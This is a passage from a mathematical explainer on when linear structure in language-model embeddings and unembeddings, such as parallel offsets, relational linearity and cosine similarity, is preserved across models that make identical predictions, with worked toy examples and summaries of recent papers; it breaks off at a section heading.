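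If two models could both represent the true distribution of text, and training found the best possible version of each, they would make the same predictions and the theorem would apply. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons this may not happen in practice. A model with a fixed dimension may be unable to represent the true distribution. The softmax also gives every token a nonzero probability, whereas some sequences of tokens never occur in real text. The theorem also requires both models to have the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues suggest that a version of it may hold for the tokens two different vocabularies share, but they don't prove this.

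### How the proof works

The proof that distribution-equivalent models are extended-linearly equivalent has five steps:

1. Equal probabilities give equal log-odds, so f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every context and token.

2. Choose enough tokens for their offsets to span G in the first model and G′ in the second. With these offsets as the columns of L and L′, the equations combine into L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), as in the earlier proof. Under the diversity condition we could choose an invertible L′ and solve for f′(x). Without it, L′ᵀ sends every vector perpendicular to G′ to zero, and nothing can recover what it loses. The proof instead uses a pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes another as far as possible. One pseudoinverse recovers the projection of f′(x) onto G′, and a second recovers P_M′ f′(x) from that projection. On the other side of the equation, Lᵀ f(x) depends only on P_M f(x). The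 result is P_M′ f′(x) = A P_M f(x), with the same A for every context.

3. Choose enough contexts for their embeddings to span F in the first model and F′ in the second. The vectors P_M′ f′(x) for these contexts span M′, and A produces all of them from vectors in M. The dimension of M′ therefore can't be larger than that of M. Swapping the two models shows that it can't be smaller either, so A maps M invertibly onto M′.

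4. Now stack the equations from step 1 over contexts instead of tokens, and use A to connect the two models' embeddings. Pseudoinverses again recover what they can, which gives P_N′ g₀′(y) = B P_N g₀(y).

5. Comparing ranks, as in step 3, shows that B has rank k. It therefore maps N invertibly onto N′.

Conversely, if two models are extended-linearly equivalent, A and B preserve the dot products between the effective parts of the vectors, so both models give the same log-odds and therefore the same probabilities.

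### Bending a coordinate without changing a prediction

The parts of the vectors outside the effective subspaces don't have to match at all. Marconato and colleagues show this with two models that have three tokens and two dimensions. The models share these unembeddings:

g(y₀) = (1, 0), g(y₁) = (1, 1), g(y₂) = (1, −1)

The offsets from y₀ are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so G is only the vertical line. If an embedding is (f₁, f₂), the three logits are f₁, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. All three contain f₁, so it cancels in the softmax and only f₂ affects the probabilities.

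The second model keeps f₂ but bends f₁ by adding a cosine to it. The paper writes the new first coordinate as f₁ + 0.2 cos(40a₁/π) without defining a₁. If we take a₁ to be f₁, three contexts could have these embeddings and probabilities, with the last four columns rounded:

| | Embedding in model 1 | Embedding in model 2 | p(y₀) | p(y₁) | p(y₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | (0, 1) | (0.20, 1) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
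| Context 2 | (0.25, 1) | (0.05, 1) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Context 3 | (0.5, 1) | (0.70, 1) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Both models give the same probabilities, but no matrix converts the first model's embeddings into the second's. In the first model, the embedding of context 2 is halfway between the other two. Multiplying by a matrix would keep it halfway, at about (0.45, 1), but in the second model it is at (0.05, 1).

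The models are still extended-linearly equivalent because M and N are the vertical line in both, and the maps between them leave f₂ unchanged. The second model could also replace the cosine in f₁ with a random number for each context and still make the same predictions.

### Weak directions in real models

The theorem covers only the embedding f(x), and a direction with no effect there can still matter earlier in the network. Many transformers produce f(x) by normalizing the last hidden vector, which involves dividing it by a measure of its size. Suppose f(x) has two coordinates, only the first of which affects the log-odds, and the model computes f(x) by dividing the hidden vector by its length. The hidden vector (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), while (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Raising the second coordinate from 0 to 4 has no direct effect on the log-odds, but it shrinks the first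 coordinate of f(x) from 1 to 0.6. All the log-odds shrink in proportion, so the model becomes less confident.

Language models appear to use this mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) ranks the directions of the unembedding matrix by their singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies each direction. In a model with 768 dimensions, the values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th. Some neurons write almost entirely to these last few directions, lengthening the hidden vector with little direct effect on the logits.

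*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tests the role of normalization more directly, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden vectors into simpler learned components. Removing one component that lies mostly along weak directions had an unusually large effect on how spread out the predicted probabilities were. The effect was smaller when the researchers held the normalization fixed during the removal, which suggests that much of it came through normalization.

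Weak directions can also have large direct effects. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, first removes two components that can't affect predictions. One is any shift that all the logits share. The other is any shift that all the hidden vector's coordinates share, but this applies only to models that use LayerNorm, a kind of normalization that cancels the shift by subtracting the coordinates' average. Once these components are removed, only directions with a singular value of exactly zero are perpendicular to every unembedding offset, so a direction with a tiny but nonzero singular value belongs at least partly to G.

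Xu tested the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the hidden vector's component along these directions with its average over other documents, then compared the results with those of changes of the same length in random directions, holding the normalization scale fixed. In every model, the changes along these directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. They also had several times the effect on the model's loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next token.

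The weak directions changed the prediction more than random directions did in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

Xu's explanation is that a singular value weights all tokens equally, while a prediction depends mostly on a few likely ones. After "She poured the milk into the", the two most likely words may be "cup" and "glass". A direction that separates these two words but hardly any others has a small singular value, yet a small change along it can reverse which word is more likely. Xu found that the weak directions carry a large share of the difference between the model's two most likely tokens. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values from the unembedding matrix also increased the loss more than deleting random ones, even though it changed the logits less.

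## When do parallel vectors stay parallel?

If two unembedding offsets are parallel in one language model, the corresponding offsets in every other model with the same predictions are parallel within N, the part of unembedding space that determines the predictions. Outside N, they can point in unrelated directions. Marconato and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 15. It holds because two offsets are parallel within N exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs of tokens are proportional in every context, and the log-odds depend only on the predictions.

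### Proportional log-odds

Let u be the offset from "easy" to "easiest" and v the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest". In a context x, the two pairs' log-odds are f(x)·u and f(x)·v. Parallel offsets make these proportional, but u and v don't have to be parallel in the whole space for that to happen. Lemma 8 of the same paper gives the exact condition. For any non-zero β,

P_N u = β P_N v exactly when f(x)·u = β(f(x)·v) for every context x

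To prove this, let w = u − βv. The equation on the left means that w is perpendicular to N. The equation on the right means that w is perpendicular to every embedding. So we need to show that these are the same thing. The projections P_G f(x) of the embeddings onto G span N. The vector w is a combination of offsets, so it lies in G, and its dot product with f(x) doesn't change if we drop the part of f(x) perpendicular to G:

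w·P_G f(x) = w·f(x)

If the left side is zero for every context, so is the right side, and vice versa. The published proof is longer and uses pseudoinverses after stacking contexts into a matrix, as in the proof of Theorem 5.

Lemma 8 lets us look for parallel offsets without seeing any vectors, by recording the two log-odds in many contexts and plotting one against the other. If the offsets are parallel within N, the points all lie on one sloping line through the origin, or all lie at the origin because both projections are zero. A line that misses the origin isn't enough, because it can appear in a model with biases when two steps are parallel in the output matrix but their bias differences aren't in the same proportion.

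No finite plot can prove that two offsets are parallel, because the lemma covers every possible sequence of tokens, but a single context off the line disproves it. After "Take it", for example, a good model of English should give "easy" a much higher probability than "easiest", and no similar idiom makes "lucky" much more likely than "luckiest". Offsets between real words are therefore unlikely to be exactly parallel. Parallel offsets also need not reflect meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that the offset between two random strings, such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te", could be parallel to the offset between two others.

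*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* showed earlier that if the log-odds for a concept such as gender depend only on that concept, the offsets that represent it are parallel within a subspace. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may be restrictive. Lemma 8 assumes only that the log-odds are proportional, and its converse also holds.

### From one model to another

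Theorem 15 now takes one more step. Let u′ and v′ be the offsets between the same tokens in a second, distribution-equivalent model. Both models have the same log-odds in every context, so if the two pairs' log-odds are proportional in one model, they are proportional in the other. Applying Lemma 8 to each model gives

P_N u = β P_N v exactly when P_N′ u′ = β P_N′ v′

The multiple β is the same in both models, so it depends only on the predictions, unlike the lengths of the offsets or the angle between them. If β = 1, the two offsets are equal to each other within N and within N′.

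Marconato and colleagues instead prove the theorem with the matrix B from extended linear equivalence. B maps the part of each offset that lies in N to the part of the corresponding offset that lies in N′, so P_N′ u′ = B P_N u. If P_N u is β times P_N v, then P_N′ u′ is β times P_N′ v′. The same reasoning works in reverse because B is invertible between N and N′. The proof also covers weighted sums of offsets, such as the average step from an adjective to its superlative, which Park and colleagues used in their tests.

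The proof makes a small mistake in setting β to the ratio of the lengths of the two projections. This ratio can't be negative, but β must be negative when the projections point in opposite directions. The ratio is also undefined when both projections are zero. The rest of the proof works for any non-zero β, so the theorem still holds.

Yao and colleagues distinguish claims about linear structure by which representations each claim treats as the same. A claim about parallelism within N treats all distribution-equivalent models as the same.

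### An example with four tokens

Suppose a model has three dimensions and every embedding has the form (a, b, 0). Suppose also that a and b vary enough between contexts for the embeddings to span the plane where the third coordinate is zero, which we can call the floor. The model has four tokens, and in the version called model 1 below, all four token vectors lie on the floor too.

Model 2 has the same embeddings, but "easiest" moves up by 5 and "luckiest" moves down by 3. Model 3 is model 2 after a change of basis that sends each embedding (a, b, c) to (a, b, c + a) and each unembedding (r, s, t) to (r − t, s, t).

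| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (a, b, 0) | (a, b, 0) | (a, b, a) |
| g("easy") | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| g("easiest") | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 5) | (−4, 2, 5) |
| g("lucky") | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| g("luckiest") | (2, 5, 0) | (2, 5, −3) | (5, 5, −3) |
| Offset from "easy" to "easiest" | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 5) | (−4, 2, 5) |
| Offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 4, −3) | (5, 4, −3) |
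| Cosine similarity of the offsets | 1 | −0.17 | −0.57 |
| Projections of the offsets onto N | (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0) | (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0) | (½, 2, ½) and (1, 4, 1) |

In all three models, the logits of "easy", "easiest", "lucky" and "luckiest" are 0, a + 2b, b and 2a + 5b, so the models make identical predictions. The log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" are a + 2b, and those of "luckiest" over "lucky" are always twice as large, at 2a + 4b.

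In model 1, the first offset is half the second, so their cosine similarity is 1. In model 2, their dot product is 2 + 8 − 15 = −5 and their lengths are √30 and √29, which gives a cosine of about −0.17. Anyone who looked only at the cosine would conclude that the two pairs were unrelated. If the height of "easiest" rose by 100 and the height of "luckiest" fell by 100, the cosine would be about −0.998, and the offsets would look almost exactly opposite.

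The offsets in model 2 become parallel again when they are projected onto N. They span all three dimensions, so G is the whole space, and projecting the embeddings onto it changes nothing. N is therefore the floor. Projected onto the floor, the offsets are (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0), and the first is half the second, as in model 1.

Model 3 shows why each model needs its own N. Its embeddings lie on the tilted plane spanned by (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which is now N. The offsets' projections onto N are (½, 2, ½) and (1, 4, 1), so β is still ½. If we projected the offsets onto the old floor, we would get (−4, 2, 0) and (5, 4, 0), which aren't parallel.

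### Parallel offsets between contexts

Marconato and colleagues don't state a version of Theorem 15 for embeddings, but we can derive one from the other half of extended linear equivalence, P_M′ f′(x) = A P_M f(x). Subtracting the equation for one context from the equation for another shows that A maps the projected embedding offsets of one model to those of the other. Because A is linear and invertible between M and M′, two embedding offsets are parallel within M in one model exactly when the corresponding offsets are parallel within M′ in the other, with the same β.

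This kind of parallelism also has a meaning in terms of predictions. As in the earlier example of the monarch of England, the dot product of an embedding offset and an unembedding offset is a change in log-odds. By the argument for Lemma 8, with the roles of embeddings and unembeddings swapped, the offsets f(x₁) − f(x₀) and f(x₃) − f(x₂) are parallel within M exactly when

change in log-odds from x₀ to x₁ = β × change in log-odds from x₂ to x₃

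for every pair of tokens. Suppose the first change of context is the one from "He" to "She" in the sentence about the monarch, and the second is the same change in a sentence about the star of a play. For the offsets to be parallel, the two changes must have the same effect, up to one common factor, on "king" and "queen", on "actor" and "actress", and on pairs with no connection to gender, such as "cup" and "glass".

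Model 1 also illustrates this. Suppose four contexts have the embeddings (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0). The offset from the first to the second is (1, 1, 0), and from the third to the fourth it is (2, 2, 0). The first change raises the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" by 3, and the second raises them by 6. For "lucky" over "easy", the increases are 1 and 2. The unembeddings in model 1 are all on the floor, so changing the heights of the embeddings doesn't change the predictions. Raising the second embedding by 4 and lowering the fourth by 4 turns the offsets into (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, −4), with a cosine of about −0.58. Their projections onto M, which is still the floor, remain (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0).

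The same rule applies to single embeddings because, unlike unembeddings, they have no arbitrary common shift. If the embeddings of two contexts are parallel within M, with P_M f(x₁) = β P_M f(x₂), then all the log-odds in x₁ are β times those in x₂. When β is positive, the two predictions differ only in temperature, a number that divides all the logits to make a prediction more or less spread out. With β = 2, for example, the prediction in x₁ is the prediction in x₂ at a temperature of ½.

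### Parallels in the whole space

The restriction to N makes no difference when N is the whole of G. All unembedding offsets lie in G, so projecting them onto N then leaves them unchanged, and offsets that are parallel within N are parallel in the whole space.

N is smaller than G only if G contains a non-zero vector perpendicular to N. As the proof of Lemma 8 showed, such a vector is perpendicular to every embedding. Therefore:

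- N = G exactly when no non-zero vector of G is perpendicular to all of F.
- M = F exactly when no non-zero vector of F is perpendicular to all of G.

The first condition is for parallels between unembedding offsets, and the second is for those between embedding offsets. To guarantee that parallels in the whole space carry over, both models must meet the relevant condition. Model 1 meets the first condition, because F and G are both the floor. Model 2 doesn't, because its G includes the vertical vector (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to every embedding. This is why the parallel in model 1 could disappear in model 2.

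These conditions are weaker than diversity, which requires F and G to fill the whole space. Model 1 has N = G and M = F, but it fails diversity because everything in it lies in the floor. Marconato and colleagues state in an appendix that M equals F only when the offsets span the whole space, and model 1 is a counterexample. None of their theorems depends on this claim.

If a model meets only half of the diversity condition, one of the two guarantees still holds. When the embeddings span the whole space, no non-zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so N = G. When the offsets span the whole space, M = F. In the three-token model whose first coordinate we could bend with a cosine, the embeddings span the plane but the offsets span only a line, so N = G but M is smaller than F, which allowed the embeddings to bend.

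In terms of rank, N = G when the unembedding offsets have rank k, where k is the effective complexity, and M = F when the embeddings have rank k. Distribution-equivalent models have the same k, so two of them can share all their parallels in the whole space even if they have different numbers of dimensions.

Real models seem to have more parallelism than Theorem 15 guarantees. Researchers often plot word vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and related offsets often look parallel in these plots. Marconato and colleagues point out that large components outside M and N would dominate such a plot. In model 2 with heights of 100 and −100, for example, the main direction would be almost vertical, and the parallel on the floor would be hard to see. They infer that these components must be small in the models whose plots show parallels.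 The theorem doesn't explain why. Unless the models happen to meet the diversity condition, something about the architecture or the training algorithm may keep the components small.

### Adding a question to the text

Relational linearity is a different pattern, in which adding a question to a text has a simple effect on the text's embedding. Let s be a text, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and q a query, such as "What is the written language?". Write sq for the text followed by the query. A model has relational linearity for q if an affine map, meaning multiplication by a matrix R followed by the addition of a vector r, turns the embedding of s into the embedding of sq:

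P_Γ f(sq) = P_Γ(R f(s) + r) for every text s

R and r depend on the query but not on the text. The equation has to hold only within Γ, a subspace of G that we choose to suit the query. For the question about language, Γ could be the span of the offsets between "English", "Italian" and the other possible answers.

Parallel offsets mean adding the same vector, up to scale, to different words. Relational linearity also allows multiplication by a matrix, which can move different texts in different directions. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tested maps of this kind on hidden vectors in GPT-J and Llama-7b. For some relations, such as those between forms of a word, multiplying by a matrix worked nearly as well as multiplying and then adding a vector. The paper takes this as a sign that the models encode such relations "multiplicatively as opposed to additively".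 This is compatible with parallel offsets between unembeddings, since the test concerned how a hidden vector becomes an output.

Theorem 14 of Marconato and colleagues gives conditions under which relational linearity carries over to every distribution-equivalent model. Taking the dot product of the equation with a vector v in Γ gives

v·f(sq) = (Rᵀv)·f(s) + v·r

So the map depends on f(s) only through its dot products with the vectors Rᵀv. Let Γ_q be the set of these vectors. By the theorem, if Γ lies inside N and Γ_q lies inside M, then the other model has relational linearity for the same query, on the subspace that B produces from Γ.

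These conditions work because they make both sides of the equation weighted sums of log-odds. Every vector in N is a weighted sum of unembedding offsets, so v·f(sq) is a weighted sum of log-odds after the text and the query. Every vector in M is the projection onto F of a weighted sum of offsets. The projection doesn't change the dot product with an embedding, so (Rᵀv)·f(s) is a weighted sum of log-odds after the text alone. The equation is therefore a rule for calculating the log-odds after the query from the log-odds before it, and any model with the same predictions must follow the same rule.

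The condition on Γ_q means the information needed for the answer must affect the prediction before anyone asks the question. This is plausible for the language of a text, because an English text makes English words more likely to come next. It's less obvious for a question such as whether the text contains a plus sign. If the diversity condition holds, M is the whole space, so the condition on Γ_q is met automatically.

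Without the condition, relational linearity can disappear. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, only the second affects the predictions, and the first coordinate of f(s) always equals the log-odds of "yes" over "no" after the question. The answer is then a linear function of f(s). Cubing the first coordinate of every embedding gives a second model with the same predictions. Three texts with the same second coordinate, whose first coordinates were 0, 1 and 2, now have first coordinates of 0, 1 and 8. Their log-odds after the question are still 0, 1 and 2, and no affine map turns 0, 1 and 8 into those numbers. Marconato and colleagues make the same point with squares.

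### Linear probes

Relational linearity matters for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a text's language, from a model's vectors. If Γ contains the offsets between all the possible answers, relational linearity guarantees that a perfect probe exists. It gives each answer y the score

(Rᵀg(y))·f(s) + r·g(y)

The softmax of these scores reproduces the relative probabilities the model would give the answers after seeing the question. Under the conditions of Theorem 14, every distribution-equivalent model then has such a probe, but the probe's weights usually differ between models. If both models have the same dimension and meet the diversity condition, we have to multiply the weights by A⁻ᵀ before using them on the second model.

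In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested this property on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used four sets of sentences, with questions about language, tense, truth and whether a sentence expresses an opinion. For each question, they trained a probe on the embeddings of the sentences alone to match the model's probabilities for the possible answers when its input also included the question. They then compared the probe's predictions with the model's probabilities on held-out sentences.

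For tense, the probe on the final-layer vectors came very close to Llama's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical, was about 0.02 for Llama and about 0.23 for Gemma. Probes on the middle layers usually picked the same answer as the model for tense and truth. Their F1 scores, which measure agreement from 0 to 1, were about 0.9 or higher in both models. For language, the F1 score was 0.98 for Llama but only 0.62 for Gemma.

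The definition can also hold trivially. If a model always gives the same answer, a probe with all its weights set to zero fits perfectly. Gemma came close to this when asked about opinions, giving almost the same probabilities for every sentence. Valer and colleagues therefore measured how much each model's answers varied before interpreting the probes. They also changed the set-up slightly by putting the question in an instruction before the sentence instead of after it. Their results suggest that relational linearity is often approximately true for ordinary sentences, but the definition requires it to hold exactly for every text.

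Other tests measure how often an affine map applied to a hidden layer gives the same top answer as the rest of the network. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that it did so more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations tested. The rate varies widely between relations. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a map for countries' capitals matched OLMo-3-7B's answer 87.5% of the time, while a map for people's fathers matched it only 7.5% of the time.

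Rohweder and colleagues could partly predict these differences without using the relation. For each person, country or other subject, they estimated what the model was likely to output after the neutral prompt "is known for" and checked how highly the answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the affine maps. That fits the idea behind the condition on Γ_q, that a linear map can find an answer if the subject already makes it prominent. But some maps succeed because many answers share a first token. For the question of where people studied, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could often match it without using any information about the person.

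### Hidden layers, exact matches and different vocabularies

Rohweder and colleagues cite the all-or-none result as a reason to think that relational linearity reflects what a model has learned, and not just how it stores its numbers. The result is only an analogy for their own experiments, because Theorems 14 and 15 cover final-layer vectors, while the maps in those experiments start from hidden vectors. Nielsen and colleagues also restrict their 2026 theorems to final-layer vectors.

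*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* extends the result to earlier layers, under the extra assumption that the rest of the network doesn't stretch or squeeze small distances too much. According to the paper, this assumption is hard to test.

Hidden layers have at least a rough counterpart to the directions outside M. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its hidden vectors. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a linear approximation to the rest of the network and the directions that this approximation sends to zero. Adding any of these directions to a steering vector leaves the approximate output unchanged, so we can't use that output to tell whether the original or the altered vector is the right one. The two may still have different effects in the real network.

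The theorems also require the two models' predictions to be exactly equal and the log-odds to be exactly proportional. Nearly equal predictions and nearly parallel offsets need separate arguments.

Finally, the two models must share a vocabulary. The proof through Lemma 8 would still work for the tokens two vocabularies have in common, if those tokens had the same log-odds in both models after every text. But even two perfect models of the same language may give them different log-odds. Suppose one vocabulary has "luckiest" as a single token and the other splits it into "luck" and "iest". Both contain the token "luck", but in the second model its probability includes the cases where the next word is "luckiest". The log-odds of "luck" over other tokens therefore differ between the models.

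## Why can nearly parallel vectors stop looking parallel?

Offsets between real words are at best nearly parallel. Researchers usually measure how close to parallel they are with cosine similarity, but a change of basis can alter the cosine similarity of any two offsets that aren't exactly parallel. The same two offsets can therefore look nearly parallel in one model and unrelated in another that makes the same predictions.

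Suppose two unembedding offsets are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, and the angle between them is about 6 degrees. If we multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding by 100 and divide the second coordinate of every embedding by 100, the offsets become (1, 0) and (1, 10). Their cosine similarity falls to 1/√101, or about 0.10, and the angle grows to about 84 degrees.

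No prediction changes. For example, a context with the embedding (3, 2) gives the two pairs log-odds of 3 and 3.2. Its new embedding, (3, 0.02), gives the same log-odds, since 3 + 10 × 0.02 = 3.2.

An invertible matrix can send any two non-parallel vectors to any other two non-parallel vectors, so a change of basis can give the pair any cosine similarity strictly between −1 and 1.

Real architectures allow some of these changes. In Llama 2, the last step before the output matrix multiplies each coordinate of the hidden vector by a learned number. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the matching column of the output matrix changes the cosines without changing the predictions. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that changes in this way is a property of the weights, not of the function they compute. They accept that training gives us one particular set of weights, whose angles are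 facts about the model we have, but argue that any more general claim requires first showing that the angles are stable across training runs.

### The same problem in recommender systems

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers, and they compared two common penalties.

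The first penalty applies to the product of the two matrices that training learns, so we can stretch any coordinate of the item vectors and shrink the same coordinate of the user vectors without changing the training objective. This makes the cosine similarity of two items arbitrary. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of scale makes all the items perpendicular to each other, as if no two had anything in common. Other choices give quite different similarities.

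The second penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately. This fixes the solution up to a rotation, so the cosines are unique. But Steck and colleagues say it's an open question whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, then learned 50-dimensional vectors. With the first penalty, three reasonable choices of scale gave very different results for which items were similar.

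*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training objectives that leave the angles between vectors undetermined, and that normalizing the vectors removes this freedom. Its position is close to that of Steck and colleagues, who also blame the freedom rather than cosine similarity itself and suggest training on cosine similarity from the start as one remedy.

Language models train on ordinary dot products. Many are also trained with a penalty on large weights, which may favour some bases over others but doesn't act directly on the embeddings f(x). Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers can have different penalties.

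### An inner product from meaning

A language model's training objective depends on its vectors only through the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't determine which angles between the vectors are the right ones. Park and colleagues start from this same difficulty and look for a principle that determines the angles.

An inner product is a generalized dot product, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product is the case M = I. Lengths and angles depend on M, so measuring them requires choosing an M.

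Their principle is based on meaning. A concept is something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the gender of a noun. The words in a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen", differ in only one concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both at once.

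A causal inner product makes the offsets of causally separable concepts perpendicular. It also converts unembedding directions into embedding directions. If M is the matrix of the inner product and γ is the unembedding direction for gender, then Mγ has a positive dot product with γ and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept separable from gender. Adding Mγ to an embedding should therefore make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the log-odds of "roi" over "king".

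To find M, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a token uniformly from the vocabulary, its values for two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, barely helps us guess its gender. They also assume that a causal inner product exists, and that there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. For Llama 2, d is 4,096.

Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, and let the columns of a matrix K be the d concept directions, scaled to length 1 under M. The columns are perpendicular under M, so KᵀMK = I. The matching embedding directions are the columns of MK. Because the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, (MK)ᵀC(MK) is a diagonal matrix. Substituting M = K⁻ᵀK⁻¹ and inverting gives

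KᵀC⁻¹K = D

where D is diagonal with positive entries. This doesn't settle M, because D can be any such matrix, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing it. They set D = I, which gives M = C⁻¹. In effect, this assumes that every concept varies by the same amount across the vocabulary when we measure it along its own embedding direction.

### The experiments

The test of 27 relations in Llama 2 used this adjusted dot product, and 26 of the relations had well-aligned offsets. Twenty-two came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of related word pairs. Four were translations between languages, and one went from common words to rarer ones, such as "bad" to "terrible". The number of usable pairs per relation ranged from 4, for pronouns and their possessives, to 63, for plurals.

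Park and colleagues also compared the 27 average directions with one another. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Most of the exceptions were pairs of similar relations, such as two changes of verb form. The capitalization direction also overlapped with most of the translation directions, perhaps because German, unlike English, capitalizes all nouns.

The directions also worked for reading concepts from embeddings and for changing predictions. The direction from French to Spanish separated embeddings of French and Spanish Wikipedia text, while the direction for gender didn't. The steering test used 15 contexts, such as "Long live the", in which the model's top prediction was "king". Adding C⁻¹ times the gender direction to the embedding raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed those of "King" over "king".

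The ordinary dot product did better in Llama 2 than Park and colleagues expected, and it also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular. But under it, the direction from common to rare words overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts, and the causal inner product reduced that overlap. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same table for its input vectors and its unembeddings.

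Counterfactual pairs cover only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no obvious pair of tokens, and that one pair can fit several concepts. Researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and Lee and colleagues give this as another example because the bridge has no natural opposite.

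### Why a change of basis has no effect

Whatever we think of the argument from meaning, the inverse covariance has a useful mathematical property. Any change of basis leaves uᵀC⁻¹v the same.

For the proof, let ḡ be the average unembedding. The covariance matrix C is the average over all tokens of

(g(y) − ḡ)(g(y) − ḡ)ᵀ

Suppose a second model has the unembeddings g′(y) = Bg(y) + b, where B = A⁻ᵀ. The shift b cancels when we subtract the average, so g′(y) − ḡ′ = B(g(y) − ḡ). The new covariance matrix is therefore C′ = BCBᵀ, and its inverse is B⁻ᵀC⁻¹B⁻¹. The offsets become u′ = Bu and v′ = Bv, so

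u′ᵀC′⁻¹v′ = uᵀBᵀ(B⁻ᵀC⁻¹B⁻¹)Bv = uᵀC⁻¹v

Dividing by the lengths that C⁻¹ defines gives an adjusted cosine, uᵀC⁻¹v / √(uᵀC⁻¹u × vᵀC⁻¹v), which is also the same in every basis. The toy model with four tokens and two dimensions shows the difference:

| | Original basis | New basis |
|---|---|---|
| Offset from "luckiest" to "easiest" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Offset from "easy" to "easiest" | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
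| Rows of C⁻¹ | (4.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.6) | (4.4, 5.2) and (5.2, 7.6) |
| Ordinary cosine | 0 | −0.71 |
| Adjusted cosine | 0.30 | 0.30 |

We can get the same result by taking ordinary cosines after whitening the unembeddings, which means multiplying them by C^(−½) so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening removes all uneven stretching and shearing, leaving only rotations and reflections, which don't affect angles. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves a related fact about a method for finding matching directions in two sets of data.

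*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* uses this kind of transformation to place embeddings and unembeddings in a shared space without changing the model's predictions.

### Token weights and hidden components

The adjusted cosine still depends on two things that the predictions don't determine.

The adjusted cosine depends partly on how much weight C gives each token. Park and colleagues weight all tokens equally, because concepts that can vary freely may still be correlated in ordinary text, so an obscure fragment counts as much as "the". If we instead give "easiest" and "lucky" 40% of the weight each in the toy model, and the other two tokens 10% each, the adjusted cosine in the table changes from 0.30 to −0.30, although the model is the same. Two models with the same vocabulary can at least use the same weights.

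The other is the part of each unembedding that lies outside N. In the last section's four-token example, models 1 and 2 made the same predictions, but "easiest" and "luckiest" were off the floor in model 2, so the "easy" and "lucky" offsets were parallel only in model 1.

The adjusted cosine is 1 in model 1, if we invert C within the floor, and exactly 0 in model 2. It is 0 because whitening turns four equally weighted points that don't lie in one plane into the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are perpendicular. Even heights of 0.001 and −0.001 would give 0, though the ordinary cosine would then be almost 1. Whitening magnifies directions in which the unembeddings barely vary, including ones that don't affect the predictions.

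Projecting the unembeddings onto N before calculating C, and then inverting C within N, fixes this problem. By extended linear equivalence, an invertible map B relates the projected offsets of any two distribution-equivalent models, so the same proof applies. The adjusted cosine then depends only on the predictions and the token weights.

### Are perpendicular directions a sign of meaning?

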